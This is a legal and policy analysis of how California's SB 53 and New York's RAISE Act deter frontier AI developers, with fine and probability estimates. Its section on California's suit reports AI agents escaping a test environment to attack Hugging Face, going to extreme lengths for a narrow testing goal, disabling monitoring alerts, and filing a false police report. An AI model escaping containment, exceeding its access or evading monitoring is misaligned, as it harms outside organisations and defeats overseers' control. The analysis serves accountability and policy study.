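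The record of revisions makes this doubtful. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and followed 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly describe 64% of significant changes in their own accounts of the revisions, and did not mention 30% of them even in general terms. They disclosed weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones.

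A Claude model did the first round of classification, and no other person independently checked Zhu's decisions. The exact percentages may therefore be off, particularly because judging whether an announcement covers a change is subjective. The 75% shows how often companies choose to loosen their promises when they revise them, but it does not measure SB 53's effect, because some of the frameworks predate the law.

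SB 53 does little to prevent this. It requires a company to justify a significant revision, but Zhu points out that the company doesn't have to list the changes. A developer could truthfully say it was adapting to new research without mentioning that it had removed a promise of outside testing.

Since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic has kept its compliance framework for the law separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go further than the law requires. The separation lets the company set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. As a result, some of its strongest promises may not be enforceable under SB 53, although general consumer law could still apply to them.

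The compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic lists the changes, which is more than the law requires, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, according to Zhu. Readers therefore can't check the list against the earlier texts.

The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or dropped one of their most important commitments, which was to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. A fine for breaking a framework cannot prevent this, because a company that removes a promise no longer has to keep it.

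### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might be able to help cause significant harm.

By February 10, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

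OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the framework required these safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the system card it published with the release.

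The Midas Project responded that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, whose organization had sponsored SB 1047, said he did not find the framework ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

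The allegations, which OpenAI denies, are not a finding that it broke the law. The dispute is still a useful test of the conditions under which a small fine changes what a company does. Outsiders spotted the possible violation within five days by reading published documents, without a whistleblower or an agency. That is much faster than the earlier estimates for a skipped outside check, partly because of the publication duties.

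The main obstacle was that the law's requirements were unclear. A court would have to decide whether high cyber risk was enough to require the safeguards, and then perhaps whether the model had long-range autonomy, which nobody can yet measure directly. If the attorney general had a 30% chance of suing and a 40% chance of winning, p would be 0.12 and the expected sanction for one violation would be at most $120,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying an important release.

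The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That would have meant editing a sentence, publishing a justification and spending some staff time, so an expected sanction of $120,000 should have made it worthwhile. Perhaps OpenAI's lawyers considered the existing wording safe, or perhaps nobody gave much thought to a law that was five weeks old.

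## California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach

Five months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a far more serious incident that SB 53 did not require it to report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, eventually sued OpenAI under much older laws.

### From the breach to the suit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the hosting company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI maintains it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

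OpenAI announced the breach on July 21, although California law did not require it to. The state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that those did not trigger the law either.

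On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin calls OpenAI a former opponent of the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* describes the request as only a change of emphasis, because the letter OpenAI sent Governor Newsom in August 2025 asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53.

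OpenAI's definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would not clearly cover an agent that takes over OpenAI's own systems, which California alleges also happened, because that might not put any outside organization's information at risk. Unless lawmakers also widened the reporting rule, a company could meet the monitoring duty without telling the state what it found. OpenAI was already adding monitoring by then, so the new duty would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor that had not started.

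Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. He argued that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Lawyers still dispute whether developers have this responsibility under the EU AI Act.

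Four private groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, were the first to sue. On November 12, they filed suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). None of the groups could have sued over these events under SB 53. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for an injunction and cite incidents at several developers, such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

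Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, although California had a financial reason to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that the AI industry brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Budget projections suggest this money helped turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus.

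### What the state is asking for

In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The Office also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Economists argue for harm-based fines on similar grounds.

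The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the UCL and a Civil Code section on public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, and the state has not brought a separate claim under that law. A violation of SB 53 could still support the UCL claim, because the UCL treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice, and the caption does not show which statutes the state is relying on. Even then, the penalty would be the UCL's $2,500 per violation instead of SB 53's $1 million.

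IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two grounds for the UCL claim, one of which is that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into released models and missed weeks of signs that agents had escaped. Florida made a similar argument about the launch of GPT-4o.

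The other ground is that OpenAI let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. This may be harder to prove if the state relies on anti-hacking laws, because they usually require intent and no employee told the agents to attack. That difficulty could explain why Bonta stresses that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the possible damage from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, so a developer could not avoid it by making its safety framework vaguer.

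Bonta seeks an injunction that would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also seeks disgorgement of profits from the conduct, the return of any money or property OpenAI acquired through it, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The suit's caption lists civil penalties and equitable relief, although KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the money as damages.

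The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The table shows three ways of counting violations, and the number of readers in the last row is invented.

| One violation for each | Number | Maximum for the two defendants |
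|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Californian who read a misleading statement | 10,000 | $50 million |

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $400,000 in about five minutes and $50 million in about 11 hours. In cases about false claims, California courts have counted violations by reader or listener, so the last row is plausible for the misleading statements but not for the unauthorized access.

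Disgorgement could bring in more, but the state would have to show which profits came from careless testing, which will be difficult. If proper safeguards would have delayed one release by three weeks, the profit at stake would be $11.5 million on the earlier assumptions. OpenAI would dispute both the delay and the link between the tests and that release.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state seemed to be picking on OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) offers some support for this, citing testimony to Congress by METR and others that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to the models themselves.

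Arguing that its testing followed common industry practice might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court weighs the danger of the testing against its value. The argument is weaker against the claim about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI told the public.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. The state points to an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

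Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the suit, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that from the public.

No court had ruled on either claim by late November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published on November 23, reports only that Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter.

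### The words in SB 53 that left the breach out

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarizes the four kinds of incident. The closest to the breach is a loss of control over a frontier model. OpenAI did lose control, but a loss of control qualifies only if it causes "death or bodily injury", and nobody has reported that the agents injured anyone. Without that requirement, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the breach.

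Unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, carries the same condition. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The wider rule on theft in an earlier draft would not have helped here, because the agents broke into another company's systems and did not steal OpenAI's own model.

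Another kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the breach fell far short of the casualties or damage the definition requires.

The remaining kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The law requires no injury for this kind, but the deception must take place outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their honesty, so the exception for tests might not have applied. It is debatable whether escaping from a test environment amounts to deceiving the developer, and whether the breach showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. The state could reasonably have decided the other way only under this part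 of the definition.

A later discovery may fit that part better. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they had done so deceptively and outside a test, OpenAI might have had to report it to the state.

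SB 53's other duties might also have been relevant. Large developers must assess the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use, and must follow their own published frameworks. According to KPBS, OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If OpenAI had committed to that monitoring in its framework, the failure was a violation even if no one was hurt, with a maximum fine of $1 million. A false statement about catastrophic risk would carry the same maximum. Bonta may have thought such claims too uncertain, or not worth pursuing when he could also seek an injunction under the UCL.

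*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. The report concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach illustrates this need, although a reporting duty would have added little in that case because OpenAI disclosed the breach on its own. The duty would have mattered more for the other losses of control. OpenAI gave Bonta's office a higher count of these than it had disclosed publicly, and the state is still trying to find out what happened in many of them.

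### What SB 1047 would have allowed

The version of SB 1047 that both houses passed in August 2024 had a wider reporting rule. It covered incidents in which a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, and this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been injured.

Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for more than two days, which seems like fair evidence of a higher risk. It is hardly reassuring that the agents would break into a company just to cheat on a test, though OpenAI could have offered that motive as a defense. OpenAI told the public that the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

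The state would also have had to show a violation to fine OpenAI. SB 1047's best-known rule, the ban on unreasonably dangerous models, fits poorly because the final text exempted models used solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". The state would have had to persuade a court that this evaluation was unreasonable. It could instead have relied on the duties that applied before training began, such as taking reasonable care, writing and following a safety protocol, and being able to shut the model down.

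If the state had proved a violation, it would also have had to meet the final text's harm condition, which theft satisfies. Since the agents used stolen credentials and obtained secret information, the state could have argued that the violation led to theft. The condition might therefore have made little difference in this case, though a court would have had to decide whether copying information counts as stealing property.

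The maximum would have been $100 million if the model had cost $1 billion in computing power. Even if the state had only a 10% chance of overcoming all these difficulties, the expected sanction would have been $10 million.

| Law | Duty to report the breach | Possible fine | Possible court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | $1 million per violation, if OpenAI broke its framework or made a false statement about catastrophic risk | Not in the penalty section |
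| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Probably | 10% of training cost, without harm | After harm or for an imminent threat |
| SB 1047, final | Probably, within 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, if the theft condition or another one is met | Yes |
| UCL and public nuisance | No | $2,500 per defendant per violation of the UCL | Yes |

SB 1047 would have added little to the court's power to order changes, since Bonta can seek such an order anyway. Its main advantages would have been earlier reports, much larger fines and outside audits. An auditor might have noticed the weak monitoring before July.

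### The author's view and the governor's

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one, according to Pho. He had been more positive in February 2026, before the breach, when he said SB 53 would make a good national standard and that it was too soon to judge the law's effects (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). He also predicted that audits could return under California's next governor.

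In his 2024 veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how the technology was developing. When he signed SB 53, he said it balanced protecting the public with letting the industry grow. Broadband Breakfast's reporter attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections, a reason Newsom did not give.

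The breach counts against Newsom's first two arguments. The models came from one of the largest developers, and one was more capable than any the company had released. They did their damage during a test, not while in use in a hospital or power plant, so a law based only on where companies deploy AI would not have covered them. SB 53 also kept a size threshold, so Newsom himself did not hold to his first objection.

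Newsom's argument about evidence is harder to dismiss, because in 2024 nobody could point to an event like this one. But the lack of evidence was also a reason to adopt a broad reporting rule, which costs companies little and supplies that evidence. Newsom could have had such a rule without accepting SB 1047's ban or fines, so Wiener's criticism is strongest on reporting. On the rest of the bill, Wiener has to assume that Newsom might have been persuaded after already refusing to sign it, and the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law at all.

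### When the enforcement probability is zero

Estimates of p usually start with the chance that someone detects a violation, but the Hugging Face breach shows the need to check first whether the law covers the event. If the state read the definition correctly, OpenAI did not violate the duty to report, so p for failing to report was zero. The expected fine was then zero under the $1 million ceiling, and it would also have been zero under SB 53's earlier $10 million ceiling. Lowering the ceiling made no difference in this case because the narrow definition removed all the deterrence the reporting duty could have provided.

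The reporting requirement may cover only some of a company's incidents, and the company can't always know in advance which ones. Suppose one serious loss of control in 20 injures somebody and so must be reported. Even if the state caught and fined every company that hid a reportable incident, a company that never reported would pay an average of $50,000 in fines per serious loss of control. If it feared lawsuits or bad publicity from its reports, it would save far more than that by staying silent.

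Someone who looked only at SB 53 would still have underestimated OpenAI's legal risk. If Bonta had a 50% chance of suing after a breach this notorious, and a 50% chance of then winning $50 million, the expected cost would be $12.5 million before legal fees. That amount is part of qL, the formula's term for outside costs, and would be enough to cancel the profit from releasing three weeks early.

That estimate applies only to events that become public. Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it, but a small organization with no security staff might never have known. The suit's caption names eight lawyers besides Bonta, as many people as the governor's budget proposal includes for all of SB 53, so the state could not bring many suits like it. General law may deter a loss of control that stays inside the company almost as little as SB 53 does, especially if OpenAI discouraged employees from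 speaking up about safety, as the state alleges.

It is also too early to credit the suit with making OpenAI safer. By August 18, the company said it had strengthened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some training, according to Diario TI. Bonta had not yet announced his investigation. OpenAI may have acted because it feared lawsuits or losing customers, or because the breach alarmed its staff. If a judge now orders similar measures, the order will add little to OpenAI's burden at first, but it would make the measures harder to relax when a competitor is about to launch.

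The effect on other developers will be a better test, but it will be hard to interpret. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, and the private suit names OpenAI's main American competitors. If Google or Meta tightens its testing next year, Bonta's suit will be only one of several possible reasons.

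## Estimating the loss of deterrence: New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York amended its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, so we can compare the weaker law directly with the stronger one it replaced. The amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Neither version has an enforcement record, so any estimate of the lost deterrence rests mostly on assumptions, and much of the work is finding out which assumptions change the estimate.

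### What changed besides the fine

A fine deters only conduct that the law forbids, so the estimate starts with the duties. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces the original Act's duties. Before releasing a model, a large developer had to adopt a written safety protocol, put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The Act also barred the developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

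*Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) makes the amended duties depend mainly on a framework that the company writes for itself. The amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the separate duties on safeguards and test records. If a company's framework allows a release that the original Act would have forbidden, the expected sanction for that release has fallen by 100%, not 90%.

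The amendment also narrowed the duty to report incidents. An earlier New York State Senate draft required a report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The original Act probably used the same definition. The amended Act requires a report of a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

The amendment made other duties stricter. It added quarterly summaries of internal risks and a transparency report for each new model. The original Act penalized false statements only if the company made them knowingly and in documents the Act required. The amended rule covers any materially false statement about catastrophic risk unless it was reasonable and in good faith, so a careless false claim now carries a fine of up to $1 million.

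Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) shows that the original Act would have let the attorney general seek an injunction. The amended penalty section, in New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), provides only for fines. Gluck's list of remedies includes injunctions, so it fits the original Act better than the amended one. To seek an injunction now, the attorney general would need another law, such as section 63(12) of the Executive Law.

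The amendment probably didn't remove the Act's whistleblower protections. Loring described them as part of the Act signed in December, but they appear in the earlier Senate draft, and the signed text already seems to omit them.

### What a company gains from each violation

The only published estimate of compliance costs comes from a critic of the bill. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several AI language models to estimate from a draft of the bill how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, compliance would cost about $214,000 to $562,000 in the first year and $56,000 to $320,000 in each later year.

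These figures are weak evidence. The draft still required outside audits, which the final Act no longer requires, and Rinehart took the wide range as a sign of uncertainty. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* used a similar method, and two of its models estimated 400 to 580 hours of work for the first year of a Californian rule on risk assessments, compared with an official estimate of 120. The models may have overestimated the work, or officials may have underestimated it.

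The hours also cover the whole law, so a company that leaves out one document saves only part of the cost. The gains in the table are assumptions. Those for paperwork fit within these totals, and those for testing and releases follow the earlier examples.

| Violation | Gain to the company | Original ceiling | Amended ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a protocol or framework | $20,000 to $300,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
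| Not sending a quarterly risk summary | $20,000 to $100,000 | No duty | $1 million |
| Not filing an ownership statement for a year | $5,000 to $20,000 | No duty | $365,000 |
| Not reporting a loss of control that injured nobody | $20,000 to $5 million | $10 million | Usually no duty |
| Dropping a promised outside evaluation without changing the release date | $300,000 to $1.5 million | $10 million | $1 million |
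| Releasing a model two weeks before a promised evaluation ends | $3.8 million to $38 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Releasing an unreasonably risky model that the framework allows | $3.8 million or more | $10 million | No duty |

The gains from early release are estimates for a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. The low figure is for a model that adds 0.5% to revenue, and the high figure is for one that adds 5%. Half of the added revenue is assumed to be profit in both cases.

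### The cut with and without outside costs

Suppose the enforcement probability, p, is 0.2 under both versions and courts impose the maximum fine. If a violation brings no outside costs, the expected sanction falls from $2 million to $200,000, a drop of 90%.

Suppose the violation also has a 20% chance of costing the company $50 million in other ways. That equals the maximum penalty in California's suit against OpenAI if a court counted 10,000 readers. These other costs have an expected value of $10 million under either version of the act, so the total expected cost falls from $12 million to $10.2 million, or by only 15%.

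The next table varies p, the chance of outside costs (q) and their size (L).

| p | q | L | Original total | Amended total | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Not applicable | None | $2 million | $0.2 million | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | $5 million | $3 million | $1.2 million | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | $50 million | $12 million | $10.2 million | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | $50 million | $4.5 million | $2.7 million | 40% |
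| 0.05 | 0.2 | $50 million | $10.5 million | $10.05 million | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | $50 million | $3 million | $2.55 million | 15% |

The percentage depends most on the size and likelihood of outside costs, which are also the hardest to estimate. If customers don't care about a violation and no other law covers it, the 90% figure is close to right.

The percentage can also mislead. It is 15% whether p and q are both 0.2 or both 0.05, but the totals are four times as large at 0.2. A company that would gain $7 million from a violation would be deterred under both versions of the Act at 0.2 and under neither at 0.05.

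### A safety step that delays a release by two weeks

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.5 billion every two weeks, more than 120 times the $12 million total. A comparison with revenue therefore suggests that neither version of the Act could make the company wait for a two-week evaluation.

But waiting would cost the company only the new model's extra profit, since most customers would keep paying for older models and the company would spend part of any new revenue on computing power. If the new model adds 1% to revenue and half of that increase is profit, a two-week delay would cost about $7.7 million.

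At q = 0.2, the amendment doesn't change the company's decision, with or without outside costs of $50 million. With those costs, both totals are larger than $7.7 million, so both versions deter the early release. Without them, the totals are $2 million and $200,000, and neither version deters it.

The amendment does make a difference if the evaluation takes three weeks. The gain is then $11.5 million, which lies between the two totals with outside costs, so the original Act would have deterred the release and the amended one does not. For a two-week delay, the amendment makes this difference only if the model adds between about 1.3% and 1.6% to revenue. No outsider can estimate a model's effect on revenue that precisely before its release, and the company probably can't either.

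Even the profit figure depends on how a delay affects later sales. If the model starts and stops selling two weeks later, the company loses much less than $7.7 million, because it still earns most of the profit. If a competitor launches first and permanently wins some of its customers, the company could lose far more.

### How the amendments could change enforcement

Holding p at 0.2 under both versions simplifies the estimate but is probably wrong, because the amendments changed both who looks for violations and how much a plaintiff can win in a suit.

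The new office in the Department of Financial Services should help detect violations. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the office and a new research center at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will review companies' frameworks together. The office's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for risk summaries, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes, so its staff can see that one is missing without investigating.

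The office is small for now. In late September, about three months before the Act takes effect, Spangler (2026) reported on its first permanent employee in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

The amendment also added a step between an incident report and a lawsuit. Under the original Act, companies had to send safety protocols and incident reports directly to the attorney general, who could ask to see the protocol with almost nothing redacted. Now the office decides whether to forward incident reports to the attorney general.

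The lower fine could also lead to fewer suits, and the fees developers pay for the office's work probably don't cover litigation by the attorney general.

So far, Attorney General Letitia James does not seem discouraged from enforcing the RAISE Act. On November 17, 2026, she announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act and other AI laws. According to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, though it is still hiring lawyers. In September, her office had urged people who work in AI to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity.

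The unit will also work on chatbots, digital scams and data security, and give technical help to other investigations in the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Those cases often have victims who complain, so the unit may still handle them before a missing risk summary. The amendments didn't create the unit, and James could have set it up under the original Act, so it should count in the estimates for both versions.

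The table starts from the earlier p of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) and shows three ways the amended Act might change it.

| Under the amended Act | Detected | Sued if detected | Won if sued | p | Expected fine | Fall from $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office helps, and suits are as likely as before | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 | $280,000 | 86% |
| The office helps, but suits are less likely | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.17 | $168,000 | 92% |
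| The office doesn't help, and suits are much less likely | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | $80,000 | 96% |

The expected fine in the best case is more than three times that in the worst. That difference matters for duties that cost little to meet, but hardly matters for a two-week delay worth $7.7 million.

### The rise in p that would offset the lower fine

The amendment cut the maximum fine to a tenth of its old level, so p would have to be ten times as high to keep the expected fine the same. That is possible only if p was 0.1 or less under the original Act. If p was 0.07, the earlier estimate for a skipped check in California, it would have to rise to 0.7. The three chances that make up p would then have to average almost 90%, and no enforcement record described so far suggests that this is realistic.

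A much smaller rise could be enough if it also makes outside costs more likely. Suppose p and q always move together, because customers and other enforcers react whenever the state wins a case. With outside costs of $50 million, the amended Act reaches the original total of $12 million once both probabilities rise from 0.2 to about 0.235. At 0.28, the amended total is $14.3 million, so deterrence is stronger than it was under the original Act, despite the smaller fine.

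That result depends on publicity, which the Act restricts. The New York State Senate text of the amending bill exempts incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public records law and requires the office to anonymize incidents in its annual reports. If the office discovers a violation and settles quietly, p may rise while q stays the same.

For later violations, a fine at the original $30 million ceiling would have deterred a two-week early release worth $7.7 million if the probability of being fined, p, was above 0.26. The office might raise p to 0.28, which would have been enough under that ceiling. The ceiling is now $3 million, so even a certain fine would be less than the gain from releasing early.

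A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would change this by imposing a fine for each day of a violation. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* gives maximums of $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Releasing the model early in this example earns about $550,000 a day, so the maximum fine would deter a first violation if p were above 0.55 and a later one if p were above 0.18. These thresholds are the same for a delay of two weeks or two months because the fine and the gain are both proportional to the number of days.

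The bill would also require yearly audits, and StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the state would license the auditors. The bill could therefore raise both p and the fine. It is only a proposal, though, and New York's previous bill lost most of its penalties after both houses had passed it.

### Common errors

The results so far all multiply p by the maximum fine, $10 million or $1 million, which assumes that a court will impose the maximum. If New York courts imposed a quarter of it, the amendment would still cut the expected fine by 90%, but it would cut the total, including $10 million in expected outside costs, by only 4%, from $10.5 million to $10.05 million. An estimate that makes this error is easy to spot because it has no separate figure for the likely award.

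Dividing the fine by a company's revenue gives the same estimate for every duty, even though the gain from a violation differs by duty. New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes under the amended Act "modest", which is true when a company releases a model early but not when it fails to send a summary, because $1 million is at least ten times what the company saves by not sending one.

An estimated loss of exactly 90% usually comes from holding p fixed. The true figure might be close to that, but anyone making the estimate should explain why a new office and a smaller award would leave enforcement unchanged.

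The mistake of counting outside costs that would arise without the RAISE Act is harder to notice. One test is to set the Act's fine to zero in the estimate. If the Act still appears to deter a violation worth $9 million, the deterrence probably comes from other laws or customers. New York's attorney general already has broad powers without the Act, and the recent FAIR Business Practices Act extended them to unfair and abusive conduct. It also removed a limit that courts had placed on cases without a wider effect on consumers, according to Orrick (2026), so she can act for businesses that a developer has misled.

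The RAISE Act's own contribution to deterrence is the difference between the company's expected costs with and without it. If the Act raises the chance of losing $50 million from 0.15 to 0.2, because companies must publish promises that others can check, it adds $2.5 million in expected outside costs. Including the expected fine, the original version added $4.5 million and the amended one adds $2.7 million, a loss of 40%.

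The same cut therefore reduces the expected fine by 90%, the company's total expected cost by 15%, and the Act's own contribution to that cost by 40%. The 15% figure helps predict what the company will do, and the 40% figure is the one to use in judging the legislature's work.

The last error is to give one number for the whole law. New York added some duties and abolished others, and any single percentage hides these changes. A figure of 90% overstates the loss of deterrence for the added duties and understates it for the abolished ones.

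### How to report the result

A useful report gives a range for each duty and compares it with the gain from violating that duty. The table below does this for the fine alone, using the gains listed earlier and a range of p for each violation. For example, p is 0.1 to 0.5 for a missing framework, which anyone can see, and 0.05 to 0.2 for a dropped evaluation under the original Act. Under the amended Act, the range for a dropped evaluation or an early release is wider, at 0.03 to 0.3, because nobody knows yet how the office and the attorney general will act.

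| Violation | Expected fine, original | Expected fine, amended | Does the fine deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing framework | $1 million to $5 million | $100,000 to $500,000 | Original, yes; amended, usually |
| Missing quarterly summary | None | $50,000 to $300,000 | Amended, probably |
| Missing ownership statement for a year | None | $73,000 to $330,000 | Amended, yes |
| Unreported loss of control, no injury | $200,000 to $2 million | Usually none | Original, if the report would do little damage; amended, no |
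| Dropped evaluation, no delay | $500,000 to $2 million | $30,000 to $300,000 | Original, often; amended, almost never |
| Release two weeks early | $500,000 to $2 million | $30,000 to $300,000 | Neither |
| Unreasonably risky release allowed by the framework | $500,000 to $2 million | None | Neither, but the original also allowed an injunction |

Fining a company for a missing ownership statement requires only a hearing at the office, not a lawsuit. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the office to publish a list of companies that have filed, so a failure to file should be almost certain to be detected. However, a state spokesperson would not tell reporters how enforcement would work.

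Outside costs belong in a separate column or a sentence after the table, so readers can see which conclusions depend on them. Expected outside costs above $1.5 million would deter a developer from dropping the evaluation under either version of the act. To deter the two-week early release, they would have to exceed about $7.7 million if the model adds 1% to revenue, and $38 million if it adds 5%.

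The report should also name the evidence that would narrow each range. The first judgment or settlement under the Act would help most, because it would show how the attorney general chooses cases and what fine a court or a company considers reasonable. The office's annual reports, which begin in January 2028, will help less because they will cover the incidents that companies reported but not the ones they hid.
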